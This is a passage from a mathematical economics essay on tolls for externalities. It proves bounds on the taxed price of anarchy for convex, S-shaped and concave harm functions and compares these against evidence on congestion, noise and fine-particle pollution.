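Other common models rule out falling marginal harm by assumption. Sandholm checks four settings in which marginal-cost prices lead people to the optimum: road traffic with one departure time, road traffic with two, a computer network and a polluting industry. All four meet the concavity condition, but the traffic and network models assume that the cost of delay is convex, and the pollution model assumes that environmental damage is convex. Convexity is a reasonable assumption for a road that gradually fills up, but it is less convincing where each addition may do less harm than the last, as with noise on a once-quiet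 lake or pollution in a river whose fish are already dead.

### Whether people would stay in the bad equilibrium

People who simply respond to the current toll stay in the bad equilibrium. Because the social cost changes at the rate l′(x) − α(x), every switch that benefits the person making it under the marginal-cost toll also reduces the social cost. Sandholm proves more generally that, for many kinds of adjustment, total welfare rises under marginal-cost prices until people reach an equilibrium. Sandholm's earlier *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* covers road networks. Steady improvement leads to the optimum if the social cost has only one low point, but at the lake it has two. To get from 0.06 to full use, people would have to raise the social cost from 0.812 to 0.824 before it fell to 0.208. That rise is tiny compared with the fall that would follow, but nobody gains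 by switching alone.

Mistakes can move people from a bad equilibrium to a better one. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) studies a finite population in which one randomly chosen person at a time reconsiders their choice. People usually pick the better option but sometimes err, and errors that lose more payoff are less likely. The probability of choosing an option with payoff π is proportional to exp(π/η), where η measures the amount of error. Each person pays a toll for the effect that their choice currently has on everyone else.

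With this price in place, whenever one person switches, their own payoff, net of the price, changes by the same amount as the population's total payoff. By a theorem of Lawrence Blume, the long-run share of time that the population spends in each pattern of choices s is then proportional to exp(U(s)/η), where U(s) is the total payoff. As η shrinks, the population spends almost all its time at the patterns with the highest total payoff, regardless of how many other equilibria there are or where people started. The result does not require concavity, so it covers cases like the lake.

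The weakness is that this can take a long time. At the bad equilibrium of the lake, a keen person gains 0.2 by paying the toll and a less keen person gains 0.2 by not paying it, so under Sandholm's rule both make the wrong choice with the same probability q. Use then settles near 0.06 + 0.88q. If q is above about 0.068, or one in fifteen, use exceeds 0.12, the toll drops, and nearly everyone soon joins. But if people err only one time in a hundred, use settles near 0.07. Among 100 people, use would reach 0.12 only if at least six of the 94 less keen people erred at once, and usually only about one does. Among 1,000 people, at least 60 would have to err at once, and usually only about nine do, so reaching 0.12 is practically impossible.

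Sandholm acknowledges that the expected wait can grow exponentially with the population. The wait can be much shorter if people interact mainly with their neighbours, because a better choice can take hold in one place and spread. This helps little at the lake, because the toll depends on total use, so a local cluster of motorboats barely changes it.

A toll-setter could instead suspend the toll for a while. Everyone at the lake would then use a motorboat, and nobody would switch to rowing when the toll returned at 0.1. But a toll-setter who does not know the demand cannot tell whether this would help. Suppose the less keen 94 percent would lose only 0.11 by rowing, instead of 0.8. Usage of 0.06 with a toll of 1 is still an equilibrium, but it now costs only about 0.163. Full use is also still an equilibrium, because 0.11 is more than the toll of 0.1, and it still costs 0.208. Suspending the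 toll would then move people from the better equilibrium to the worse one. Before the suspension, the toll-setter would have seen the same usage and toll in both cases.

### Similar traps in other models

Bandhu and Lahkar (2021), in *Implementation in Large Population Games with Multiple Equilibria*, analyse a bad equilibrium in a game where the externality is a benefit, so the corrective toll is a subsidy. People choose how much effort to put into something, such as education or adopting a new technology, that is more rewarding when others do it too. The subsidy for each unit of effort equals the benefit it currently brings to others. If nobody makes any effort, one person's effort would benefit no one else, so the subsidy is zero and no one has a reason to start. They prove that this equilibrium is stable, so a population that begins near it returns to it, although an outcome with more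 effort would be better overall.

They think waiting for lucky mistakes would take too long, and propose asking people about their costs instead. The planner uses the reports to calculate the efficient outcome, then assigns each person an effort level and a matching payment. Because each person is too small to affect the calculation, telling the truth is strictly the best choice for everyone. This avoids the trap, but only by giving the planner information about preferences that the planner is assumed to lack under the taxed price of anarchy. People must also disclose private information, and the planner must process all the reports.

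In *Staged Entry*, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026) study firms that pay to enter a market in stages. Entry can become cheaper as more firms attempt it, because they learn from one another, or more expensive, because they compete for finance. In their calibration to US data, well-timed taxes and subsidies raise welfare by slightly less than 1 percent in the central scenarios, excluding any gain from moving between equilibria. They also construct an example of an economy in an inferior equilibrium and present it as a reason for a "big push", a policy large enough to move the economy to a better one.

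A fixed tax rate can lead to more than one equilibrium. Anderson and Duanmu (2023), in *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change*, model an economy in which the government sets a tax per unit of emissions and all other prices adjust. In one of their examples, the same rate allows several equilibria with different total emissions, so there may be no rate that guarantees emissions below a given target. Even the rate given by the usual optimality conditions can lead to an inefficient equilibrium. A quota fixes total emissions and leaves the price to the market, but the government still has to choose the right quota. Their example has several equilibria because many markets interact. In the game with a single resource, a constant toll meets the falling curve α at only one level of use or along one flat stretch, so it cannot create separate equilibria like the two at the lake.

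## For which externalities can a toll keep the loss bounded?

A toll can keep the loss bounded for every demand if the marginal externality l′ never falls as use grows, or falls by at most a known factor. How steeply l′ rises makes no difference. Babaioff and colleagues prove several such guarantees, each for a specific toll. A small change to one of these tolls makes its guarantee much stronger.

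### Harm that grows at a steady or rising rate

If l is convex, every equilibrium x̂ under the marginal-cost toll is optimal for any demand, so TPoA(l) = 1. This is because each user who left would lose at least l′(x̂) and reduce the harm to others by at most that much, while each person who joined would avoid a loss of at most l′(x̂) and add at least that much harm.

The result holds no matter how sharply the harm grows. For example, when l(x) = x¹⁰⁰, a toll of 100x⁹⁹ reduces the price of anarchy from infinity to 1.

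A convex function can have kinks, where its slope, and therefore the toll, jumps upward. Suppose l′ is 1 up to half use and 3 beyond it, and everyone's alternative cost is 2. People join while the toll is 1 and leave once it is 3, so the game has no exact equilibrium and use stays near one half. By convention, such a game has a price of anarchy of 1, which is not misleading here because half use is optimal.

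### Slopes within a fixed range

A constant toll avoids the multiple equilibria of the marginal-cost toll, but it charges the wrong price at most levels of use. Babaioff and colleagues limit the damage by choosing the constant carefully. With M and m again standing for the largest and smallest values of l′, they set

t = √(M·m),

the geometric mean of the two. They prove that the price of anarchy is then at most √H, the square root of the slope ratio, compared with H under the marginal-cost toll.

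As in the proof for the marginal-cost toll, only the people positioned between an equilibrium x̂ and an optimum x* matter.

- If x̂ is above x*, too many people use the resource. In the equilibrium, the extra users add harm at a rate of at most M. In the optimum, each of them stays away and loses at least α(x̂⁻), which is at least t by the equilibrium condition. The ratio is at most M/t.
- If x̂ is below x*, too few people use it. In the equilibrium, each missing user loses at most α(x̂⁺), which is at most t. In the optimum, they add harm at a rate of at least m. The ratio is at most t/m.

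Raising the toll reduces M/t and increases t/m. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at t = √(M·m), where both are √H. If the slope of l ranges from 1 to 16, the options look like this:

| Constant toll | Bound when too many people use the resource | Bound when too few do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
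| 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The marginal-cost toll has a guarantee of 16 for this range. The toll can be as low as 1 at an equilibrium with too many users and as high as 16 at one with too few, so the opponent can exploit both extremes.

The constant toll also requires less knowledge. The proof uses only M and m, so a toll of 4 guarantees a ratio of at most 4 for every externality function whose slope stays between 1 and 16. The toll-setter does not need to know which of these functions applies or to measure current use. If the toll is twice or half what it should be, the upper bound on the ratio doubles.

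At the lake from the previous section, l′ is 1 up to a usage level of 0.12 and 0.1 beyond it, so the constant toll is √0.1, or about 0.316. Everyone there would lose at least 0.8 by rowing, so everyone pays the toll and uses a motorboat. The equilibrium at 0.06 disappears, and only full use, the optimum, remains. Other demands lead to different results:

| Demand at the lake | Ratio under the marginal-cost toll | Ratio under a constant toll of 0.316 |
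|---|---|---|
| 6% would lose 1.2 by rowing, the rest 0.8 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 13% would lose 0.11, the rest nothing | 8.5 | 1 |
| 12% would lose 0.32, the rest nothing | 1 | 3.1 |
| Worst demand | 10 | 3.16 |

In the second row, the marginal-cost toll allows too many motorboats. If 13 percent of people already use them, the toll is only 0.1 and they carry on, causing a harm of 0.121 to avoid losses of about 0.014. This kind of bad equilibrium can bring the ratio close to H even though the steep part of l covers 12 percent of the population. A ratio that close to H requires a very short steep part only when the equilibrium has too few users. In the third row, people who gain just over 0.316 from a motorboat pay the constant toll to use one, although each of the first users adds harm at a rate of 1.

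No toll guarantees a ratio below √H for every function with slope ratio H, but a particular function may allow a better guarantee. At the lake, raising the constant toll from 0.316 to about 0.42 lowers the worst ratio from 3.16 to 2.37, because it keeps out more of the people who gain little. The higher toll also raises the worst ratio with too few users, which was 1.9 at the lower toll, but not above 2.37.

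### Why only falls in marginal harm matter

The slope ratio is the same whether l′ rises or falls, so it makes some easy cases look hard. Let l(x) = x + 7.5x², whose slope rises steadily from 1 to 16. The constant toll is 4. If everyone's alternative cost is just over 4, everybody pays the toll and the social cost is 8.5, compared with 3.7 at the optimum, where one in five does. The marginal-cost toll would produce the optimum, because l is convex. For l(x) = x², the slope starts at zero, so H is infinite and the constant-toll theorem gives no guarantee.

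Babaioff and colleagues deal with this by asking how close l′ is to a function that never falls. Suppose there is a non-decreasing function L′ such that, at every usage level x,

L′(x) ≤ l′(x) ≤ γ·L′(x)

for some factor γ of at least 1. They prove that a toll of L′(x) then guarantees a ratio of at most γ.

The three-step proof introduces a second game with the same demand but an externality function L that starts at l(0) and has slope L′.

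1. L is convex, so any equilibrium x̂ under the toll L′ minimises the social cost of the second game.
2. At every usage level, the social cost of the real game is at least that of the second game and at most γ times as much. The people who stay away lose the same amount in both games, and the harm differs by a factor of at most γ.
3. The real cost of x̂ is therefore at most γ times its cost in the second game. That cost is no higher than the second game's cost at the real optimum x*, which in turn is no higher than the real cost of x*.

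The toll L′ never exceeds the true marginal harm, so it never keeps out people who should use the resource, and all the loss comes from letting in too many. A higher toll can balance these two errors, as it did with the constant toll. Babaioff and colleagues do not take this step, but their two-case argument extends to a toll of √γ·L′(x) and gives a guarantee of √γ.

If x̂ is above x*, consider anyone at a position z between them. Then

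l′(z) ≤ γ·L′(z) ≤ γ·L′(x̂) = √γ·t(x̂) ≤ √γ·α(x̂⁻) ≤ √γ·α(z).

The first inequality is the assumption about γ. The second holds because L′ never falls, the third because x̂ is an equilibrium, and the last because α never rises. So the harm from each extra user is at most √γ times what that user would have lost by staying away.

If x̂ is below x*, then for anyone at a position z between them

α(z) ≤ α(x̂⁺) ≤ t(x̂) = √γ·L′(x̂) ≤ √γ·L′(z) ≤ √γ·l′(z).

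Each missing user loses at most √γ times the harm they would have added. Summing this bound over everyone between the two levels, and adding the costs common to both outcomes, gives SC(x̂) ≤ √γ·SC(x*) in either case.

The constant-toll proof compared the largest slope anywhere with the smallest slope anywhere. This proof compares slopes separately at each position, so a rise in l′ does not worsen the bound. The earlier theorem is the special case in which L′ is the constant m, so that γ is H and the toll √H·m equals √(M·m).

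Because this toll never falls as use grows, people end up with the same price and essentially the same outcome wherever they start. For example, a fuel shortage at the lake would have no lasting effect. If the toll jumps upward and use hovers around the jump, the two chains of inequalities still hold with any toll between the values just below and just above the jump.

It remains to find the best L′. For each x, let L′(x) be the lowest value of l′ at x or at any higher level of use. This function never falls and never exceeds l′. The factor it needs is the largest fall D, which is the largest ratio of l′ at one usage level to l′ at a higher one. No other choice of L′ does better. If x is below y, any valid L′ must satisfy l′(x) ≤ γ·L′(x) ≤ γ·L′(y) ≤ γ·l′(y), so γ is at least l′(x)/l′(y). The result is

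TPoA(l) ≤ √D.

For l(x) = x², D and the taxed price of anarchy are both 1, although H is infinite. D never exceeds H, so this bound is always at least as good as √H.

For example, a harm might have a slope of 1 up to a usage level of 0.4, 16 from there to 0.7, and 4 beyond that. H is then 16, but the slope falls only once, from 16 to 4, so D is 4.

| Usage level | Marginal externality l′ | Lowest l′ at or beyond this level, L′ | Toll √D·L′ |
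|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The new toll guarantees a ratio of 2, while the constant toll of 4 and the marginal-cost toll each guarantee 4. The marginal-cost toll's guarantee is D in general because its proof compares a slope only with slopes at higher levels of use. Suppose 71 percent of people would lose 4.1 by staying away and the rest would lose nothing. Under the marginal-cost toll, all of the 71 percent can end up using the resource, since they pay only 4 at that level of use. They also all use it under the constant toll. The social cost is then 5.24, about 3.1 times the optimum of 1.67. The new toll rises to 8 at a usage level of 0.4 and stays there, so use stops at 0.4, which is the optimum.

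Babaioff and colleagues mention S-shaped harm, where marginal harm shrinks after some load, as a realistic reason to doubt convexity. How much this matters depends on where the curve levels off. The next table uses a logistic curve, l(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − c))), shifted down so that harm starts at zero. It is steepest at the midpoint c.

| Midpoint c | Slope ratio H | Largest fall D | Constant-toll guarantee √H | Guarantee √D |
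|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 746 | 746 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 746 | 2.4 | 27.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5,507 | 1 | 74.2 | 1 |

If harm accelerates until most people use the resource, a toll can come close to the optimum at every level of demand. The guarantee is weak if harm rises mostly while few people use the resource and then stays nearly flat over a wide range of use.

### Harm that stops growing

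If l′ falls all the way to zero after having been positive, D is infinite. A toll may still keep the loss small, as a harm that grows steadily until half the population uses the resource and then stops shows:

l(x) = min(x, 1/2).

The marginal-cost toll here is 1 up to half use and zero beyond it. Full use is therefore free, so it is an equilibrium even if everyone's alternative cost is tiny. The harm is then 1/2, although abstaining would have cost almost nothing, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost has no upper limit.

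A constant toll t between 0 and 1 does much better. If the equilibrium has too many users, the extra users add harm at a rate of at most 1, and each would have lost at least t by staying away. The ratio is therefore at most 1/t, as before. If the equilibrium has too few users, the bound t/m doesn't help because m is zero, so the social costs must be compared directly. The worst case is an equilibrium at half use when full use is optimal. Half use already causes the full harm of 1/2, and each person in the other half of the population loses up to t, for a social cost of up to 1/2 + t/2. Full use would have a social cost of 1/2, so the ratio is at most 1 + t.

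The guarantee is the larger of 1/t and 1 + t. It is smallest when the two are equal, so t² + t = 1, which gives t ≈ 0.618 and a guarantee of about 1.618, the golden ratio. No other toll, constant or varying, does better. Let p be the toll at half use. If half the people have an alternative cost of p and the rest have an alternative cost of zero, half use can be an equilibrium with a ratio of 1/p. If everyone has an alternative cost of p, half use can be an equilibrium with a ratio of 1 + p.

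The loss stays bounded because the harm is already large when it stops growing. The optimum cannot involve full use without including all of that harm, and the losses of those who stay away are small next to it. If the harm stops growing earlier, at a usage level s, the optimum at full use is cheaper and the same losses weigh more heavily:

| Usage level s at which harm stops growing | Best constant toll | Guarantee |
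|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 32.1 |

So a finite D is enough for a bounded loss, but not necessary. Background harm can bound the loss even when D is infinite, because the taxed price of anarchy never exceeds l(1)/l(0).

### The shapes of real externalities

Which of these guarantees applies in practice depends on measurements of harm, and the evidence differs greatly between traffic delay, noise and air pollution.

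Delay is the externality best suited to the marginal-cost toll. British transport planners use speed-flow curves, which relate the speed on a road to the volume of traffic. According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A5.4 Marginal External Costs* (2025), an extra vehicle in these curves has little effect where traffic flows almost freely and a much larger effect on a congested road. Delay in these curves is therefore convex. But the curves are part of a model, and they are least reliable when traffic exceeds a road's capacity, where their shape matters most. The Department warns that flow above capacity has in principle broken down, and that little evidence exists about how traffic then behaves. If delay levelled off in a jam, l would be S-shaped.

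*Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) found that traffic density has a moderate and linear effect on delay in Bangalore. A linear function has a slope ratio of 1, so if the harm is linear, a constant toll is optimal for every demand. The paper also calculates that optimal charges would reduce travel times only slightly, mainly because of the shape of the congestion externality. A taxed price of anarchy of 1 therefore means that a toll can achieve the optimum, but it doesn't show how much people would gain.

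Noise, by contrast, rises only logarithmically as lorries join the traffic (Alpine Convention, 2018). For vehicles of the same kind, ten times the traffic adds about 10 decibels whether the road was quiet or busy, so each extra vehicle adds fewer decibels than the one before.

Loud noise also does more damage per decibel, which works in the opposite direction. *Cost of noise* lists yearly costs per household for one extra decibel of aircraft noise, based on values from the UK's environment department. Including sleep disturbance, the cost rises from €68 at 45 decibels to €267 at 75. If road noise followed the same pattern, the marginal harm of a vehicle would still fall steeply:

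| Noise level (decibels) | Traffic, relative to first row | Cost of one more decibel (€ per household per year) | Marginal harm of a vehicle, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 68 | 1 |
| 55 | 10 | 147 | 0.22 |
| 65 | 100 | 222 | 0.033 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 267 | 0.004 |

The rising cost per decibel offsets only a small part of the logarithm's flattening. But D depends only on the range of noise that the tolled vehicles can produce. If a road's noise level is 55 decibels without them and 65 when everyone drives, the marginal harm falls by a factor of 6.6, and the guarantee √D is about 2.6. On a road that is otherwise silent, the range is wider and the guarantee is weaker.

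Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve relating harm to exposure for fine particles (PM2.5, those 2.5 micrometres or less across). *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, which updates the evidence review behind the World Health Organization's air quality guidelines, found 31 studies of how health risk varies with the level of PM2.5 exposure. Six of them, from Australia, Japan and elsewhere, found no departure from a straight line for deaths from all causes. Large European and Canadian studies found a curve that is steepest at low concentrations and then flattens. A US study of people insured through Medicare found that the curve is steepest in the middle, which would make it S-shaped.

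Even the Medicare evidence is mixed. *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* cites an analysis by Di and colleagues in which an extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre raised the risk of death by 7 percent overall, but by 14 percent when they counted only years with exposure below 12 micrograms. The slope at low exposure is therefore about twice the average slope. If the slope halved as exposure rose, the guarantee would be √2, about 1.4. The true fall would be somewhat larger, because the 7 percent figure includes the low-exposure years.

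Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistical model. *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, by Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall, takes two curves from the same earlier study. In one, the logarithm of risk rises in proportion to the concentration, so cleaning up the dirtiest air brings the largest benefit per unit, and D is 1. In the other, the logarithm of risk rises with the logarithm of the concentration, and each further unit of cleaning brings a larger benefit than the last. *Blue Skies Bluer?* (2015) calls this second case "perplexing". As with the lake, a marginal-cost toll would then charge drivers less per car in a city with dirty air than in an otherwise identical city with clean air, and the dirty city could stay dirty for that reason.

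The flattening may also be an artefact. Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2024), in *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship*, simulated populations in which risk rises in a straight line and found that standard estimates can still show a flattening curve. All three work for NERA, an economic consultancy. Their simulations show that this error is possible, but not that it explains the European and Canadian results. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* summarises three large studies from North America and Europe that found linear or flattening curves, with no safe threshold.

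Toll-setters can act before the dispute is resolved. If the slope lies between a known value and twice that value, a constant toll at the geometric mean of the two guarantees a ratio of 1.4, whether the curve is straight or bends. The range may be narrower for a toll on one source of pollution. Suppose other sources already produce 8 micrograms, the tolled cars can add at most 2, and marginal harm falls no faster than in inverse proportion to the concentration. Then D is at most 10/8, and the guarantee is 1.12.

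Most activities cause several kinds of harm at once, and the toll has to cover their sum. If one harm rises at a steady rate, it keeps the slope of the total above zero. *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease Mortality Associated with Ambient Air Pollution* found that the risk of death from cardiovascular disease rises steeply at low particle exposure and then flattens, while the risk from lung cancer rises almost in a straight line. Even if the cardiovascular slope fell to zero, the lung cancer slope would keep D finite. If the cardiovascular slope fell from 4 to 0 while the lung cancer slope stayed at 1, the total slope would fall from 5 to 1, and a toll could guarantee a ratio of √5, or about 2.2.

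Delay outweighs the other externalities of city driving. In the Department for Transport's worked example for London in 2030, an extra kilometre by car costs other people 72 pence in congestion, compared with 0.7 pence in local air pollution and 0.3 pence in noise. The marginal harm of driving on a busy London road therefore probably rises with traffic, and a marginal-cost toll is safe. On a quiet Alpine road where noise is the main harm, the marginal harm probably falls as traffic increases, and the constant toll or the toll √D·L′ gives the better guarantee.

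## For which externalities does every toll fail?

A constant toll keeps the price of anarchy at or below √H, where H is the slope ratio. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no toll, even one that rises, falls or jumps as use changes, can guarantee a price of anarchy below √H for every externality function with slope ratio H. Since H has no upper limit, some externality functions leave an arbitrarily large loss under every toll.

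### Two demands that defeat any toll

The proof uses an externality function like the one at the lake, but with a much shorter steep part. Harm starts at zero, and l′ is 1 up to a usage level of 2ε and 1/H beyond it, where ε is tiny. The opponent needs to know only one value of the toll function, the price p = t(ε) that users pay when a fraction ε of the population uses the resource.

If p is at least 1/√H, the opponent picks a broad demand, in which everyone would lose exactly p by staying away.

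1. At a usage level of ε, the toll equals everyone's alternative cost. Nobody gains by switching, so ε is an equilibrium.
2. Its social cost is ε + (1 − ε)p, which is at least 1/√H.
3. Full use would cost only 2ε + (1 − 2ε)/H, which is close to 1/H.
4. The ratio is therefore at least (1/√H) / (2ε + 1/H), which tends to √H as ε shrinks.

If p is below 1/√H, the opponent picks a narrow demand. People up to position ε + ε² would lose p by staying away, and everyone else would lose nothing.

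1. The people around position ε are indifferent at a toll of p, so ε is again an equilibrium.
2. Its social cost is ε + ε²p, which is at least ε.
3. If nobody used the resource, the cost would be only (ε + ε²)p.
4. The ratio is therefore at least 1/((1 + ε)p). This is more than √H/(1 + ε), which also tends to √H.

(If p is zero, the narrow demand has an optimum that costs nothing, and the ratio is infinite by convention.)

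When a fraction ε of players uses the resource, the toll-setter cannot tell whether many equally keen players are waiting to use it or none are. If many are waiting, the toll should be low enough to let everyone in, because most of them would do little harm. If none are, the toll should be high enough to keep out the few players already using it, because they do a lot of harm.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the toll that separates the two cases is 0.1. At that toll, the broad demand has an equilibrium that costs 0.1001, compared with 0.0102 at full use. The narrow demand has one that costs 0.0001, compared with 0.00001 if nobody used the resource. Other tolls improve one ratio and worsen the other:

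| Toll at usage ε | Broad demand: cost at ε relative to full use | Narrow demand: cost at ε relative to no use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 98 | 1 |

### The exact value for a family

Together with the guarantee from the constant toll, the proof shows that the taxed price of anarchy is exactly √H, as a supremum over functions with a slope ratio of at most H. The proof gives a sequence of functions that approach √H as ε shrinks, although Babaioff and colleagues word their theorem as if a single function reached it. Each function falls slightly short because its steep part also adds some harm at full use.

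To calculate by how much every toll fails, let s be the length of the steep part, and let the opponent use both demands at the usage level s, with the narrow demand ending there. If the toll at s is p, the broad demand gives a ratio of (s + (1 − s)p) / (s + (1 − s)/H) and the narrow one gives 1/p. The toll-setter's best choice of p makes these ratios equal. A constant toll of p keeps the ratio at or below this common value for every other demand, so the value is the function's exact taxed price of anarchy.

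| Length of steep part, s | H = 2 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.37 | 3.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 3.06 | 7.31 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 3.15 | 9.58 |
| Limit as s shrinks (√H) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |

The lake has s = 0.12 and H = 10, so the constant toll of about 0.42, which guarantees a ratio of 2.37, is the best possible toll of any shape.

Non-decreasing externality functions can have any value of H, so the taxed price of anarchy for the whole family is infinite. If a function has a finite H, a toll tailored to it keeps the loss finite, but no single bound on the loss holds for all such functions.

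### A bound for a single function

Babaioff and colleagues give no lower bound for an arbitrary externality function, but one follows from their two demands if l(0) = 0. For any usage level x between 0 and 1, let p be the toll at x.

- Under the broad demand, everyone would lose p by staying away. The equilibrium at x costs at least (1 − x)p, and full use costs l(1), so the ratio is at least (1 − x)p / l(1).
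- Under the narrow demand, only people up to position x would lose p, and the rest would lose nothing. The equilibrium at x costs l(x), and no use costs xp, so the ratio is at least l(x) / (xp).

If we multiply the two ratios, p cancels. Whatever the toll, the product is at least (1 − x)·l(x) / (x·l(1)), so at least one of the ratios is no smaller than its square root. Hence, for every x between 0 and 1,

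TPoA(l) ≥ √[ (1 − x)·l(x) / (x·l(1)) ].

The average harm per unit of use is l(x)/x at level x and l(1) at full use. The bound is large if this average falls steeply as use grows. If l is convex, the average never falls, so the bound is below 1 and does not improve on the known value of 1.

If l is concave, meaning that l′ never rises, the average is highest near zero use. Letting x shrink to zero then gives the bound

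B = √( l′(0) / l(1) ).

For these functions, the bound is nearly exact, because a constant toll of √(l′(0)·l(1)) guarantees a ratio of at most B + 1. If an equilibrium has too many users, each extra user adds harm at a rate of at most l′(0) and would have lost at least the toll by staying out, so the ratio is at most B. If an equilibrium has too few users, each missing user loses at most the toll by staying out. By concavity, the harm at an optimum x* is at least x*·l(1), so these losses add at most B to the ratio.

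| Externality function | Lower bound B | Taxed price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1/2) | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| min(x, 0.01) | 10 | 10.5 |
| The lake | 2.19 | 2.37 |
| ln(1 + 9x) | 1.98 | between 1.98 and 2.98 |
| ln(1 + 99x) | 4.64 | between 4.64 and 5.64 |
| √x | infinite | infinite |

The two logarithms resemble the noise from tolled vehicles that increase a road's traffic tenfold or a hundredfold. The second has a slope ratio H of 100, so the general guarantee of √H would be 10.

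The last row is a single function, l(x) = √x, for which every toll fails. The bound at usage level x is √(1 − x)/x^(1/4), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The function l is smooth for x > 0, but its slope becomes infinite as x approaches zero. Among concave functions with l(0) = 0 and some harm at full use, the taxed price of anarchy is infinite exactly when the slope at zero is infinite.

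An infinite taxed price of anarchy can overstate the practical problem. For l(x) = √x, the bound is 10 when x is one in ten thousand and 100 when x is one in a hundred million. In a city of a million people, where one person is the smallest possible share, the bound is about 32. For l(x) = x^0.99, the taxed price of anarchy is also infinite, but the bound reaches 2 only when x is about one in 10⁶⁰. For l(x) = x, it is 1. A little background harm also makes the taxed price of anarchy finite. If l(x) = 0.01 + √x, the ratio without any toll is at most 1.01/0.01 = 101.

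### Whether the opponent has to see the toll

By definition, the opponent chooses demand after the toll-setter has announced the toll, but two demands fixed in advance do almost as much damage. With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001 as before, everyone in the broad demand would lose 0.1 by staying away. In the narrow demand, the keenest 0.0001 of the population would lose 0.101 and the rest would lose nothing.

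If the toll at ε is at most 0.101, then under the narrow demand the keen few pay it and the ratio is 9.9. If the toll at ε is higher and the toll function is continuous, the broad demand has an equilibrium at or below ε, with a ratio of at least 9.8. A toll-setter who knows that demand is one of these two curves, but not which, therefore cannot guarantee a ratio below 9.8. If the two curves are equally likely, the average ratio is still at least 5.4.

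The taxed price of anarchy is a ratio, so both errors count equally even though they differ greatly in absolute size. The bad equilibrium of the broad demand wastes about 0.09 per member of the population, and that of the narrow demand wastes about 0.00009. A toll-setter who wanted to minimise the expected cost under the coin toss would charge a low toll, such as 0.05. The broad demand would then lead to the optimum, and the narrow one would waste almost nothing in absolute terms.

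The broad demand doesn't have to be flat either. Suppose people's losses fall linearly from p to zero along the population, and the steep part of l is vanishingly short. An equilibrium near zero use then has a ratio of p²H²/(2pH − 1), whatever the slope. The narrow demand still gives a ratio of 1/p. For H = 100, the toll-setter's best choice is p ≈ 0.139, and the ratio is 7.2 instead of 10.

### The role of the worst equilibrium

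Some tolls fail even when there is only one equilibrium. If everyone would lose 0.0999 by not using the resource and the toll is a constant 0.1, the only equilibrium is that nobody uses it. Its social cost is 9.8 times that of full use.

Under the marginal-cost toll, by contrast, the optimum is also an equilibrium, so the whole loss depends on people settling in a bad one. If they reliably settled in the best equilibrium, the toll would give a ratio of 1 even for √x. Sandholm's result on occasional mistakes gives some reason to expect this in the long run, and it can happen much sooner in the examples from the proof than at the lake. Suppose 10,000 people would each lose 0.1, and nobody uses the resource because the marginal-cost toll is 1. If three people use it by mistake at the same time, usage passes 0.0002, the toll drops to 0.01, and everyone else wants to join. At an error rate of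 one in a thousand, about ten people would make this mistake at once.

### Restrictions on demand that would help

Babaioff and colleagues allow every non-increasing demand. Some restrictions would hardly weaken their result. For example, the toll-setter might know that at most a fraction y of people would lose anything by staying away. The opponent can then apply the broad demand to those people only, which replaces the bound for a single function with

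√[ (y − x)·l(x) / (x·l(y)) ], for any x below y.

For √x this depends only on x/y, so the taxed price of anarchy is infinite even if only one person in a hundred wants the resource.

Knowing a minimum loss from staying away would help the toll-setter more. Suppose H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, and everyone would lose at least 0.005 by staying away. With no toll, everyone uses the resource, and the social cost is 0.0102. The optimal social cost is at least 0.005, so the ratio is at most about 2. The minimum loss rules out the narrow demand, in which most people would lose nothing by staying away.

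Knowing the shape of demand would help with every externality function. Suppose α(x) = a·g(x), where the toll-setter knows the positive, continuous function g but not the scale a. A suitable toll then guarantees a ratio of at most 2, even when the externality function is √x.

1. The optimal share of users never falls as a rises. Each usage level x is therefore either optimal for some scale a(x) or inside a gap that the optimum jumps across at scale a(x).
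2. Set the toll to a(x)·g(x). If the true scale is above a(x), the next person in line would lose more than the toll by staying away, so use grows. If it is below a(x), use shrinks. People therefore end up at the optimum, or hovering around it, unless the true scale is exactly one at which the optimum jumps.
3. At such a scale, two levels x₁ < x₂ are both optimal, and every level between them is an equilibrium. The harm there is at most l(x₂), and the losses of those who stay away are at most the losses at x₁. Each of these amounts is no larger than the optimal social cost, so their sum is at most twice that cost.

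For √x with a flat demand of unknown height, this toll is a constant 1, and the worst ratio is only 1.25. The toll works because demand curves that differ only in scale never cross, so a usage level and the price people pay there identify the whole curve. But the opponent's two demands coincide or cross near ε, so the same usage and price fit both.

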